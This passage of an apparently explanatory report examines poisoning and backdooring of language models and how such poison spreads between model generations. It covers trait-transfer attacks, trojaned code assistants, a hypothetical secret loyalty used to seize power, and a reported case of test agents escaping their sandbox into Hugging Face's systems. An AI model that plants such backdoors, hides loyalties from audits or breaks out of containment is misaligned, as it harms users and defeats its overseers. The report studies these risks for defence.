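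The much larger figure in the same article is harder to interpret. Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, examined more than four million models and flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. Suspicious files are not necessarily attacks, and false alarms seem to have been common, since The Next Web says a later JFrog scanner eliminated 96% of them. Calling Hugging Face "full of malware" is therefore an exaggeration, although a hundred dangerous files could still harm many people if one of them is popular.

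### How far an altered copy would spread

An attacker who uploads altered weights starts with no users, so they have to offer something the original developer doesn't. Abliterated copies, which no longer refuse requests, are an obvious choice. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated copy. ProjectDiscovery calls these copies the most popular reason people download altered weights without checking them, though it poisoned an ordinary model itself.

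There seem to be no public figures on how many people have downloaded a deliberately poisoned model, or on how often uploaders imitate a known developer's name as Mithril Security did. Many people accept models that have been modified at least twice, which account for 7% of downloads. But those downloads are presumably divided among a great many models, and an attacker who poisoned one would reach only its users.

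Taking over a trusted account or the hosting site would give an attacker far greater reach. The Next Web describes similar attacks on ordinary software in 2026, including one in which attackers replaced PyTorch Lightning, a popular tool for training models, with a version that stole passwords. The replacement was available for 42 minutes, which is dangerous because many systems download new versions automatically. Users probably replace their models less often than other software, so a brief swap would reach fewer of them, but those who downloaded the poisoned copy might keep it for months.

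This is why the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 was so worrying. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of the site's production systems, according to Zeng and colleagues' summary of the company's account. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor CBS News reports that the agents altered any hosted model, but neither explains whether the agents could have done so or how anyone ruled it out. Users who had saved their files' hashes before July could check for changes themselves, but a hash downloaded from the site afterwards would be weaker evidence.

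### Whether openness helps

In the same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a letter urging governments not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated" and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The Hugging Face investigation supports the second argument. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models misclassified its analysis of the break-in as an attack.

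Anthropic did not sign the letter. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite was "at least as likely".

The demonstrations support both sides. Outside researchers could discover these weaknesses because they had the weights, and an attacker could use the same access to exploit them. Open weights also help with detection. Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs the model's files, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. Anyone who doubts a copy of an open model can compare it with the original, which Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security is necessary for reliable detection.

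Comparing a model's weights with the original's works best against edits like Lazarus, which make large changes to a handful of neurons. These changes stand out because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning is harder to single out because its changes are mixed with those that gave the model its advertised new skill. The comparison would reveal only that someone had fine-tuned the model, which the uploader had probably already disclosed.

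A copy that exactly matches the original can still be poisoned if the developer or an insider poisoned the original. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that the real need is for verified histories, reproducible training and evidence of tampering. Keeping the weights private prevents strangers from circulating altered copies, but employees with access can still change them, and customers have no file to inspect.

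## Poison that passes from one model to the next

If a developer's model is poisoned, the next version may be poisoned too. Developers now use existing models to write training examples, rewrite web pages, grade answers and do some of the research for new models, so a flaw in an existing model could pass to the new one. Programmers have known about a similar problem for decades, because they also use their tools to build new versions of those tools.

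### Thompson's compiler

The classic account is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture in which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, builds the argument in three stages.

Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" starts with the puzzle, which programmers set one another for fun, of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and copy that too.

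Thompson next shows that a compiler can retain information its source code no longer contains. His compiler for the language C was written in C, so each version compiled the next. C has short codes for invisible characters. To add a code for the vertical tab, a programmer first writes that character's number, 11, into the compiler's source, then compiles and installs the result. After that, the programmer can replace the 11 with the new code. The source no longer contains 11, but each compiler passes the number on to the next.

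In the last stage, Thompson adds two hidden changes to the compiler. The first makes it detect the Unix login program and compile it to accept a password known to Thompson as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon notice this, so the second makes the compiler detect its own source and insert both changes into it. Thompson compiles the altered source once, installs the result and restores the clean source. After that, any new compiler built from clean source with the installed one is also corrupted, and reading the source doesn't reveal the changes. He concludes that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

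According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson actually ran this attack, though he never released the compiler. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The victims noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, perhaps without ever realising what it was.

A cruder attack reached the public in 2015, when criminals persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools. By one estimate, the copy added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone apps, including WeChat. Apple's own tools were clean, so developers could use them to rebuild their apps.

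### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's answer to Thompson, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler as a check on the first. Suppose somebody supplies a compiler *A* and its source code *S*, and says that *A* is what you get when *A* compiles *S*. The check needs an independent compiler *T*, and goes as follows:

1. Use *T* to compile *S*. Call the result *X*.
2. Use *X* to compile *S*. Call the result *Y*.
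3. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit by bit.

The files *X* and *A* will differ because *T* and *A* translate C into different machine instructions. But if *X* and *A* are both faithful translations of *S*, they do the same thing, so they must produce the same output when they compile the same source, and *Y* should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's changes, *Y* will lack them, so *Y* and *A* will differ.

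The check works only if *T* can compile *S* and the compiler that *S* describes is deterministic. *T* can be slow, and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this job. A match shows only that *A* corresponds to *S*, so somebody still has to read *S*. To defeat the check, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack.

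Wheeler, who credits the original idea to Henry Spencer, proved formally that the method works under its assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that he had corrupted on purpose. The makers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for building other software, have since used the method and got identical files on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler points out that this adds only limited confidence, because those versions have so much in common.

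### How far the analogy goes

A poisoned model that writes training data for its successor resembles Thompson's compiler. If the data looks clean and the training code is clean, people could inspect everything that went into the successor without finding the flaw it inherited.

But a compiler controls every byte of the program it produces, while a model usually supplies only part of its successor's training data. The rest comes from the web, people and other models, and later training may weaken whatever the successor inherits. An ordinary backdoor also has no equivalent of Thompson's second change, which acted whenever the compiler compiled itself. The backdoor needs a trigger, and people who use a model to generate training data may never type one.

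Wheeler's check fails for models because it depends on an exact match. A developer who suspects that model *A* corrupted the training data it wrote for its later versions could have an unrelated model *T* write the data instead, train a model *X* on it, have *X* write data for a model *Y*, and compare *Y* with *A*. Rounding differences alone would usually give *Y* and *A* different weights.

Gensyn's method of fixing the order of every sum would remove the rounding differences, but the check would still fail. The source code *S* determines exactly what an honest compiler should output, but two honest models asked to explain photosynthesis write different explanations because nothing determines exactly what they should write. *X* would therefore differ from *A* in behaviour as well as in its weights, and *Y* would not match *A* even if nobody had tampered with anything.

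### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models. They told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and filtered out any answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the cat. Clarke and colleagues used a similar method to make a model answer in German.

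The original effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Draganov and colleagues note that when a Qwen model trained on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the effect fell almost to zero. A short calculation suggests why a shared start would matter. Suppose the student has weights *w* and the teacher has *w* + *d*, where *d* is a small change that includes the trait. The difference between their outputs on any text is then about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

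Δ = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, so *d* · Δ = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the text is about. If the two started from different models, *d* is no longer small and the argument doesn't apply. The argument also doesn't establish how far the student moves. It covers only teachers whose weights have changed, which excludes the one used by Nief and colleagues, because they gave it its trait through an instruction.

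The effect was fragile in the researchers' experiments. They trained the students with adapters and varied the adapters' size, measured by the number of columns in *B*. One Qwen student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in 1.0% after training with 2 columns, 50.4% with 32, and 22.0% with 256. A love of cats passed on best with 8 columns and a love of eagles with 64, but a love of dolphins never passed on at any size they tried. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of an adapter, and Llama 3.1 did not show it.

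The effect also depended on the wording around the numbers, where an ordinary line of setup text in effect became a trigger. The student that named the wolf 50.4% of the time had a standing instruction that it was Qwen, both in training and during the test. Without that instruction, the figure dropped to 12.9%. The contrast was sharper for students that had trained with an instruction that they were ChatGPT. One named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that instruction and 0.9% under the Qwen one.

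This evidence does not fully establish that subliminal learning is an artefact of adapters. The effect was strongest and most reliable in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation there because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Still, the results suggest that a trait is unlikely to pass this way to a newly pretrained successor, because its training starts from different weights and updates all of them. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes several versions of one pretrained model and uses one to write examples for another.

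In the Phantom Transfer attack, training on short answers to ordinary questions made other models favour the United Kingdom. The attack works even when the model that writes the answers and the model trained on them did not start from the same model. Draganov and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 write the answers and trained models from several families on them. The table shows the share of answers in which each model named the target as its favourite, which models trained on clean answers never did.

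| Model trained on Gemma 3's answers | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |

Llama 3.1, which learned nothing from the number lists, learned a good deal here, while Gemma 4 hardly picked up the preference for Reagan although it belongs to the teacher's own family. Similarity between the models' weights therefore probably does not explain how these preferences spread. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn shared associations in pretraining, so small choices of wording and framing point them all towards the same person or place. Consistent with this, the preference survived paraphrasing and passed on better through open-ended requests, which leave more room for such choices. A student trained on 5,000 answers to very open-ended requests named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with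 less than 20% for moderately open-ended ones.

However, the method is unpredictable. GPT-4.1 failed to produce data that made other models favour Stalin, perhaps because it would not adopt the role. When the researchers altered a teacher's internal calculations to make it favour a target, its answers praised the target openly, but students usually picked up less of the preference than they did from the subtle data.

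Mixing in clean data weakens Phantom Transfer. In one test, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. A poisoned model that wrote 5% of its successor's training examples would therefore probably pass on little of the preference. It could pass on a great deal if it wrote nearly all of them, as when a company trains a small model entirely on a larger one's answers.

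### Whether ordinary poison reaches synthetic data

Synthetic data is text that a model has written for use in training. Because a poisoned model still answers most questions normally, its synthetic data may contain very little poison. To measure how much, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a few thousand examples, 2% of them poisoned. They then had it answer ordinary questions of the kind developers use to produce synthetic data, and counted the answers that contained the payload.

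The paper's text puts this share below 0.1%, but its tables show up to 1.1% for planted opinions and facts and up to 0.45% for backdoors. The conclusion is much the same with either set of figures, because the poison was rarer in the synthetic data than in the data that had poisoned the model.

Poison can fail to pass from one model to the next because few questions trigger it. A model trained to praise Donald Trump does so when the conversation turns to him. Liang and colleagues searched question sets containing more than four million questions, and at most 0.24% concerned the subject of the poison. Raising the poison rate does not help the attacker, because somebody else chooses the questions.

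Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data strongly resists ordinary poisoning. This is convincing for backdoors, because if the payload appears without its trigger, the successor's training data has no example that connects the two. It is less convincing for false beliefs, because if even 0.1% of a million synthetic answers repeated a false claim, the successor would train on 1,000 of them. Whether that is enough depends on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters for beliefs, and the evidence on that is mixed.

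Even a model that has not been poisoned can pass on a planted belief when it rewrites poisoned web pages. But in the rewriting test by Graf and colleagues, only 34.3% of the documents kept the claim in question-and-answer form, so the next model's training data would less often show the claim as an assistant's reply to a user.

An attacker can get more poison into synthetic data by designing it to spread. Liang and colleagues inserted the payload into ordinary answers on unrelated subjects instead of writing separate poisoned examples. The model then learned to produce the payload in answers on almost any subject. The table shows the highest share of poisoned synthetic data they got with ordinary poison and with one of the best versions of the new method.

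| Planted content | Ordinary poison | Poison designed to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a politician | 0.2% | 85.6% |
| A false value for a mathematical constant | 1.1% | 62.4% |
| A recommendation of one company | 0.06% | 87.8% |

These shares are far above the 2% in the original training data, so the poison could in principle grow from one generation of models to the next. The attack was about as strong in models trained on the synthetic data as in the poisoned model that generated that data.

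The drawback is that a model that praises a politician in most of its answers, even those about cookery or algebra, will soon be withdrawn. The researchers made the insertions harder to spot in the training data. A detector that looked for sudden jumps in how predictable the text was caught 87.2% of poisoned examples when the insertions were placed at random, but 29.2% when the researchers chose the places carefully and had a model write linking phrases. It wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples in both cases. These changes help hide the poison in the first dataset, but not in the model's answers.

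The method also weakened some backdoors. One backdoor, which made a model refuse requests after a trigger, worked every time in its ordinary form but 58.3% of the time in the spreading form. Mixing the two forms raised the success rate back to 100%, but Liang and colleagues warn that the mixture may not work as well in the successor model.

Thompson's compiler avoided this conflict between spreading and hiding because it tampered with only two programs. To do the same, a poisoned model would have to behave normally with users and change its behaviour only when its work would shape another model.

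### A secret loyalty that hands itself on

A sufficiently capable model might be able to recognise such work. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough note published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, describes how a secret loyalty could spread this way and let its beneficiary seize power. Each of the argument's several premises could be false.

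The poisoning begins when someone plants a loyalty in a company's model. The attacker could be a foreign state, an employee, another AI system with aims of its own, or some combination. Someone with inside access could plausibly do this. According to the note, AI companies probably cannot yet reliably stop an insider from swapping a deployed model for a different one, which would be easier than poisoning the training data.

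The loyalty must then get past the company's tests. In January, the note's author thought that tests of a model's behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty, but expected this to change as models became better at keeping secrets. That view may already be too optimistic for loyalties that appear only in narrow circumstances. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that small models with such loyalties passed tests of this kind.

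Next, AI has to do nearly all of the company's AI research. While people still choose the data, read the code and examine the results, a model with a hidden loyalty has fewer opportunities to act on it and is more likely to be caught. If AI systems do this work, the model can tamper with its successors' training so that they share its loyalty.

This premise has the least evidence. In the experiments on subliminal learning and synthetic data, people designed the transfer and the models only produced text. A loyal model would have to plan the transfer, hide it from whoever checks the data and code, and make the loyalty strong enough to survive the rest of the successor's training. It could advance its beneficiary's interests in many ways, but it can reach a successor only through the company's training process, so defenders know where to look. This helps them less if the company relies on copies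 of the same model to check that process.

Finally, every superintelligent system the company builds has to inherit the loyalty, and together they have to be powerful enough to seize control. The attacker would have to plant the loyalty separately at other companies, so rival models could probably expose or resist the disloyal ones. Rival models would help much less if one company had pulled far ahead.

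The note describes two variants that use a password. In the first, the password switches on the loyalty. An insider hides the password in the company's code or in the instructions its models receive, and each running copy that reads it passes it on to the copies it works with. The infected copies then tamper with the next model's training. In the second, the password removes all of the model's refusals, and the insider has the model help plant a loyalty in later systems. The author finds this variant much less worrying but possibly harder to defend against.

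The author believes these attacks could become catastrophic only once AI is far more capable than the models of January 2026, roughly when it matches human experts at AI research. The case for studying them earlier is that good defences take time to develop and experiments could show when the danger is getting close.

A more basic objection is that a goal is harder to instil than a fixed response. The gibberish backdoor needed 250 documents because the model had to learn only one association. A loyal model has to detect when a situation matters to its beneficiary, estimate whether it would be caught, and choose an action that wasn't demonstrated in training. If the training goes slightly wrong, the model may learn something broader, such as support for authoritarian governments in general, which testers would notice more easily. Even the fixed command that Hu and colleagues planted in their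 agents took far more than 250 documents.

The reply is that a capable model already has most of the necessary knowledge, including what a given government wants and how a secret agent behaves, and can play the part when given a one-sentence instruction. Training would only have to make it adopt the role without being told. This weakens the objection, but playing a role on instruction is still easier than keeping to it for months, across unfamiliar tasks and through further training. Phantom Transfer has made models name a particular country or religion as their favourite, which is far simpler than scheming on its behalf. Forethought lists it as an open question whether innocent-looking data could teach a model such sophisticated behaviour.

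If a loyalty turns out to need many more examples than a backdoor, an insider who controls part of post-training could still supply them. But the extra examples would leave more for investigators to find, provided the company had kept a tamper-proof record of its training data. The author thinks companies will more likely than not keep such records by the time these attacks become truly catastrophic.

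## What poisoned models would do to software and AI services

A model with a full secret loyalty is still hypothetical, but one with a simple backdoor or a planted belief could already do a lot of damage through the work people give it. Software is the clearest case, because programs keep running long after a model writes them.

### How much code AI writes

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that Google's engineers still have to approve it. Anthropic's finance chief puts the company's share above 90%, while Microsoft's chief executive has given a figure of 20% to 30% for some of its code. Thubron collects these and similar figures in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is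 now written by AI* but warns that they are hard to compare, because some companies count new code, others count the code they release, and some include work in which AI only assisted.

Surveys of programmers put AI's share of code closer to half. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found that 90% of developers use AI coding agents weekly and that AI generates 47% of new code (Cross, 2026: *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes points out that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

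An attacker who poisoned the leading AI coding product could probably reach a large part of professional programming, because a few suppliers dominate the market. According to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026), businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, and two companies took 70% of it, with one taking more than half. However, spending is only a rough guide to use, and a company may sell several models.

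### How one weakness would reach many programs

Suppose a poisoned model leaves out a permission check whenever it writes a certain kind of server program. A programmer asks it for a new feature, and the feature works when the programmer tries it. A colleague approves the code, and the company releases it with the check missing. If the code belongs to a library, a package of ready-made functions, every program that uses the library may have the same weakness.

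The number of weak programs depends on how often each step goes the attacker's way. If the model writes *R* pieces of code, a share *t* of them meet the trigger condition, the attack succeeds at rate *s*, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the results, then

weaknesses released = *R* × *t* × *s* × (1 − *d*).

If a trigger appeared in 1% of 10 million pieces of code, the attack worked 50% of the time and reviewers caught 90% of the bad code, 5,000 bad pieces would get through. These figures are invented, except for the 50%, which is about what Hu and colleagues measured for their largest agent when its ordinary trigger appeared once. Reviewers who caught 99% would let through 500, which could still be plenty for an attacker who wants to enter one particular company.

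In the first example, reviewers would also catch 45,000 copies of the weakness. Somebody might notice the pattern, but only by comparing many cases, because a single reviewer would see one missing check, assume it was an ordinary mistake and fix it.

Human programmers also forget permission checks, but their mistakes are scattered, so an attacker has to search each program for them. Someone who poisoned a model would know in advance what to look for and roughly where. If the model wrote the weakness the same way each time, defenders who recognised it could also search all their code for it.

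### Code assistants that researchers poisoned

Researchers were poisoning code assistants before agents became common, when most assistants just suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. To make an assistant suggest insecure code, an attacker would normally add examples of that code to its training data, where a scanner could find them.

*TrojanPuzzle* (2023) describes a way to leave part of that code out of the poisoned training examples. The attacker replaces one word in the insecure line with a different word in each example. The replacement also appears earlier in the same example, so the model learns to copy a word from the earlier text into that position. If a programmer's own file contains the missing word in the right place, the model copies it and completes the insecure line. In the paper's example, the word comes from a line that appears at the top of many ordinary programs,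 so the programmer would supply it without any prompting from the attacker.

A later attack, CodeBreaker, disguises the insecure code instead. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) describes using GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code until conventional scanners and language models no longer recognised it as insecure, although the weakness remained exploitable. The rewritten code was in the working part of the program, so a developer could not remove it by deleting comments from the training data.

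Both attacks evaded the detectors available at the time. Today's models are much better at finding weaknesses in code, but an attacker could also use them to write better disguises, so these results are weak evidence of whether similar attacks would go undetected now. They do show that a developer can't rely on searching the training data for known insecure lines. An attack could also do more damage now, because an agent may write whole files and run commands before anyone looks, while a programmer who accepted suggestions one at a time had a chance to read each of them.

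### DeepSeek's code and political terms

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion weights, wrote worse code when the request mentioned certain political subjects. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the tests. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant phrases about who the code was for, such as a financial institution or a company in Taiwan. They tried 121 combinations and ran each task five times with each combination, for a total of 30,250 answers.

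When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of the model's code was vulnerable to attack. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur community, and every version had severe weaknesses. One had working accounts and an administrator's page but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

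Each combination produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet result of 27.2% represents 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the usual rate of 19% would give. If that 19% also comes from 250 answers, a rise this large would appear by chance alone in one or two of the 121 combinations. Chance explains the overall pattern less well, because the subjects that made the code worse are all ones that the Chinese authorities consider sensitive. Another AI model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

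These phrases acted somewhat like triggers, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things. CrowdStrike suggests that these associations then affected the code the model wrote, but says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause. Researchers call this kind of side effect, where training on one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere, emergent misalignment.

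The effect was also small and inconsistent, which counts against sabotage. Nearly three quarters of the code for the Tibetan control system had no serious weaknesses, and CrowdStrike's examples had several kinds of flaws, so a saboteur would not know which one to exploit. By contrast, ProjectDiscovery's deliberate backdoor did the same thing in all 50 tests that contained its trigger.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program. The researchers ran the model without an outside filter, so the refusals came from the weights. DeepSeek may well have trained the model to refuse such requests, but the weaker code is more dangerous than a refusal because it looks finished. A Tibetan organisation that installed that code would be equally exposed whether sabotage or an accident of training had caused the flaws.

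### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers can reach many AI users without tampering with a model. LiteLLM is a popular free program that passes requests from other software to AI models. On March 24, 2026, a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. According to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, the group had obtained the maintainer's login details by compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process used.

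The code added to LiteLLM stole passwords and access keys. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Hijacks LiteLLM's PyPI Package* explains that it ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the same campaign through several other products, from Trivy on March 19 to another Python package on March 27.

Red Sky Alliance says LiteLLM is downloaded about 3.4 million times a day and that the malicious versions were available for about three hours. At a steady rate, that would be about 425,000 downloads. The number of victims would be far lower, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many are set to install a specific older version.

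Several security teams independently spotted the malicious code the same day because they could read it. Users could then check their version number against the two bad ones. The remedy was laborious but clear. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, the security company Sonatype advised victims to remove the package, replace every password and key it might have accessed, and look for anything else the attackers had left behind. Sonatype added that rebuilding the affected systems from a clean copy might be safest.

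A poisoned coding model would be hard to clean up after, because withdrawing it would not repair the code it had already written. Its weaknesses would be spread through thousands of programs, each with its own owner and versions, and the owners might not know which parts of their code the model had written.

But the LiteLLM attack also supports Banerjee and Aarne's view that criminals have little reason to poison models. TeamPCP could collect passwords within hours of publishing its code. A poisoned coding model would mainly suit an attacker willing to wait and wanting to stay undetected.

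### False medical claims in training data

When a model gives advice, the harm depends on whether people act on it. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from an American government health agency. They used the Pile, a large public collection of text, and compared models trained on the poisoned text with clean ones. Outsiders have no access to GPT-4's training data, so NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, can't be right that the attack poisoned "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4".

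Replacing 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000, was enough to make the models significantly more likely to give harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor still worked at the same share. *AI Models Show Dangerous Susceptibility to Medical Misinformation, NYU Study Finds*, an anonymous summary on tnsafetycom.pages.dev, says that the models then gave incorrect medical advice more than 7% of the time. It also says that the study covered 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and that GPT-3.5 wrote the false text. Clean models make medical mistakes too, so the poison accounts for only part of that error rate.

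The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical tests, according to TechSpot. Such tests can miss falsehoods that concern only a few subjects. If five of a test's 1,000 questions touch on a poisoned subject, a model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point, which is too little to attract attention. A hospital that chose its model by these scores would have had no reason to avoid the poisoned one.

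Neither fine-tuning the models to follow instructions nor changing the prompts removed the falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues also found that planted beliefs survived post-training, though in Graf and colleagues' experiments a planted preference mostly faded.

The team described hiding poison from human readers by putting a fake article in a web page's code, where a crawler would still collect it. Their example was an invented study claiming that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A doctor would reject that at once, so a subtler falsehood, such as one about how two common drugs interact, would be more dangerous.

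The researchers proposed checking the model's answers instead of cleaning the model. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed relationship between them in a knowledge graph, a database of established facts such as which drug treats which disease. It works with any model and runs on an ordinary computer. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models.

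That would be a large improvement, provided the program did not also flag many of the 930 sound answers, since doctors soon learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong. The check also depends on the database. It could flag a new treatment as false, and it may miss a bad recommendation made up of true statements.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It targets 49 countries from 150 web domains, according to a NewsGuard report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, counted 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024. In February 2025 the project argued that the network was aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports.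 The project called this tactic "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested leading chatbots the following month. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

A second audit got a much lower figure. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21, or 5%, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, linked to one of the network's sites, but most of these disputed the claim or called it unverified, and only four used the link to support it.

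The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that repeated a claim in order to debunk it. In their own test, 14 of the 160 answers to five of NewsGuard's questions linked to a Pravda site. They also asked five narrow questions of their own, which closely matched stories on the network, and 20 of the 160 answers linked to a Pravda site. None of the 96 answers to questions about well-known false claims linked to one.

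They conclude that there is little evidence of grooming and that the cause was "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They reason that successful grooming would have affected all kinds of questions. This is the weakest part of their argument, because someone who floods the web with false articles should expect the most success on subjects with few other articles. Grooming would therefore produce much the same pattern as data voids. Both explanations can also be true. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids.

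The lower figure is still more informative about everyday use, because it separates repeating a claim from disputing it. But it comes from 13 English questions asked on one day in April 2025, and the chatbots differed considerably. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, and nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot.

Whether any of this is poisoning depends on where the chatbots got the claims. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written by American Sunlight Project researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers to the "internal corruption" of language models, which suggests training. Meduza's headline mentions training data, but the NewsGuard passage Meduza quotes refers to "retrieved data", meaning pages the chatbots look up. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, now describes grooming as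 getting content into what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize".

The evidence points mostly to retrieval. All four chatbots in the second audit could search the web, and a chatbot that links to a particular article has probably just looked it up. Claims about recent news are also likely to be newer than the model's training data. Some Pravda articles may well have entered training data too. Asking the same model the same questions with web search switched off would help separate the two causes.

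Alyukov and colleagues warn that exaggerating such campaigns is also harmful. Russian operators overstate their influence to justify their budgets, and alarm about disinformation can make people distrust reliable news too.

### The Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic

A customer can also lose trust in a model that shows no sign of poisoning. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

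A Pentagon memo from March called Claude "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. It also said that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the first designation on August 27, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what the Pentagon asks it. To make any change, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

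Lin found no basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

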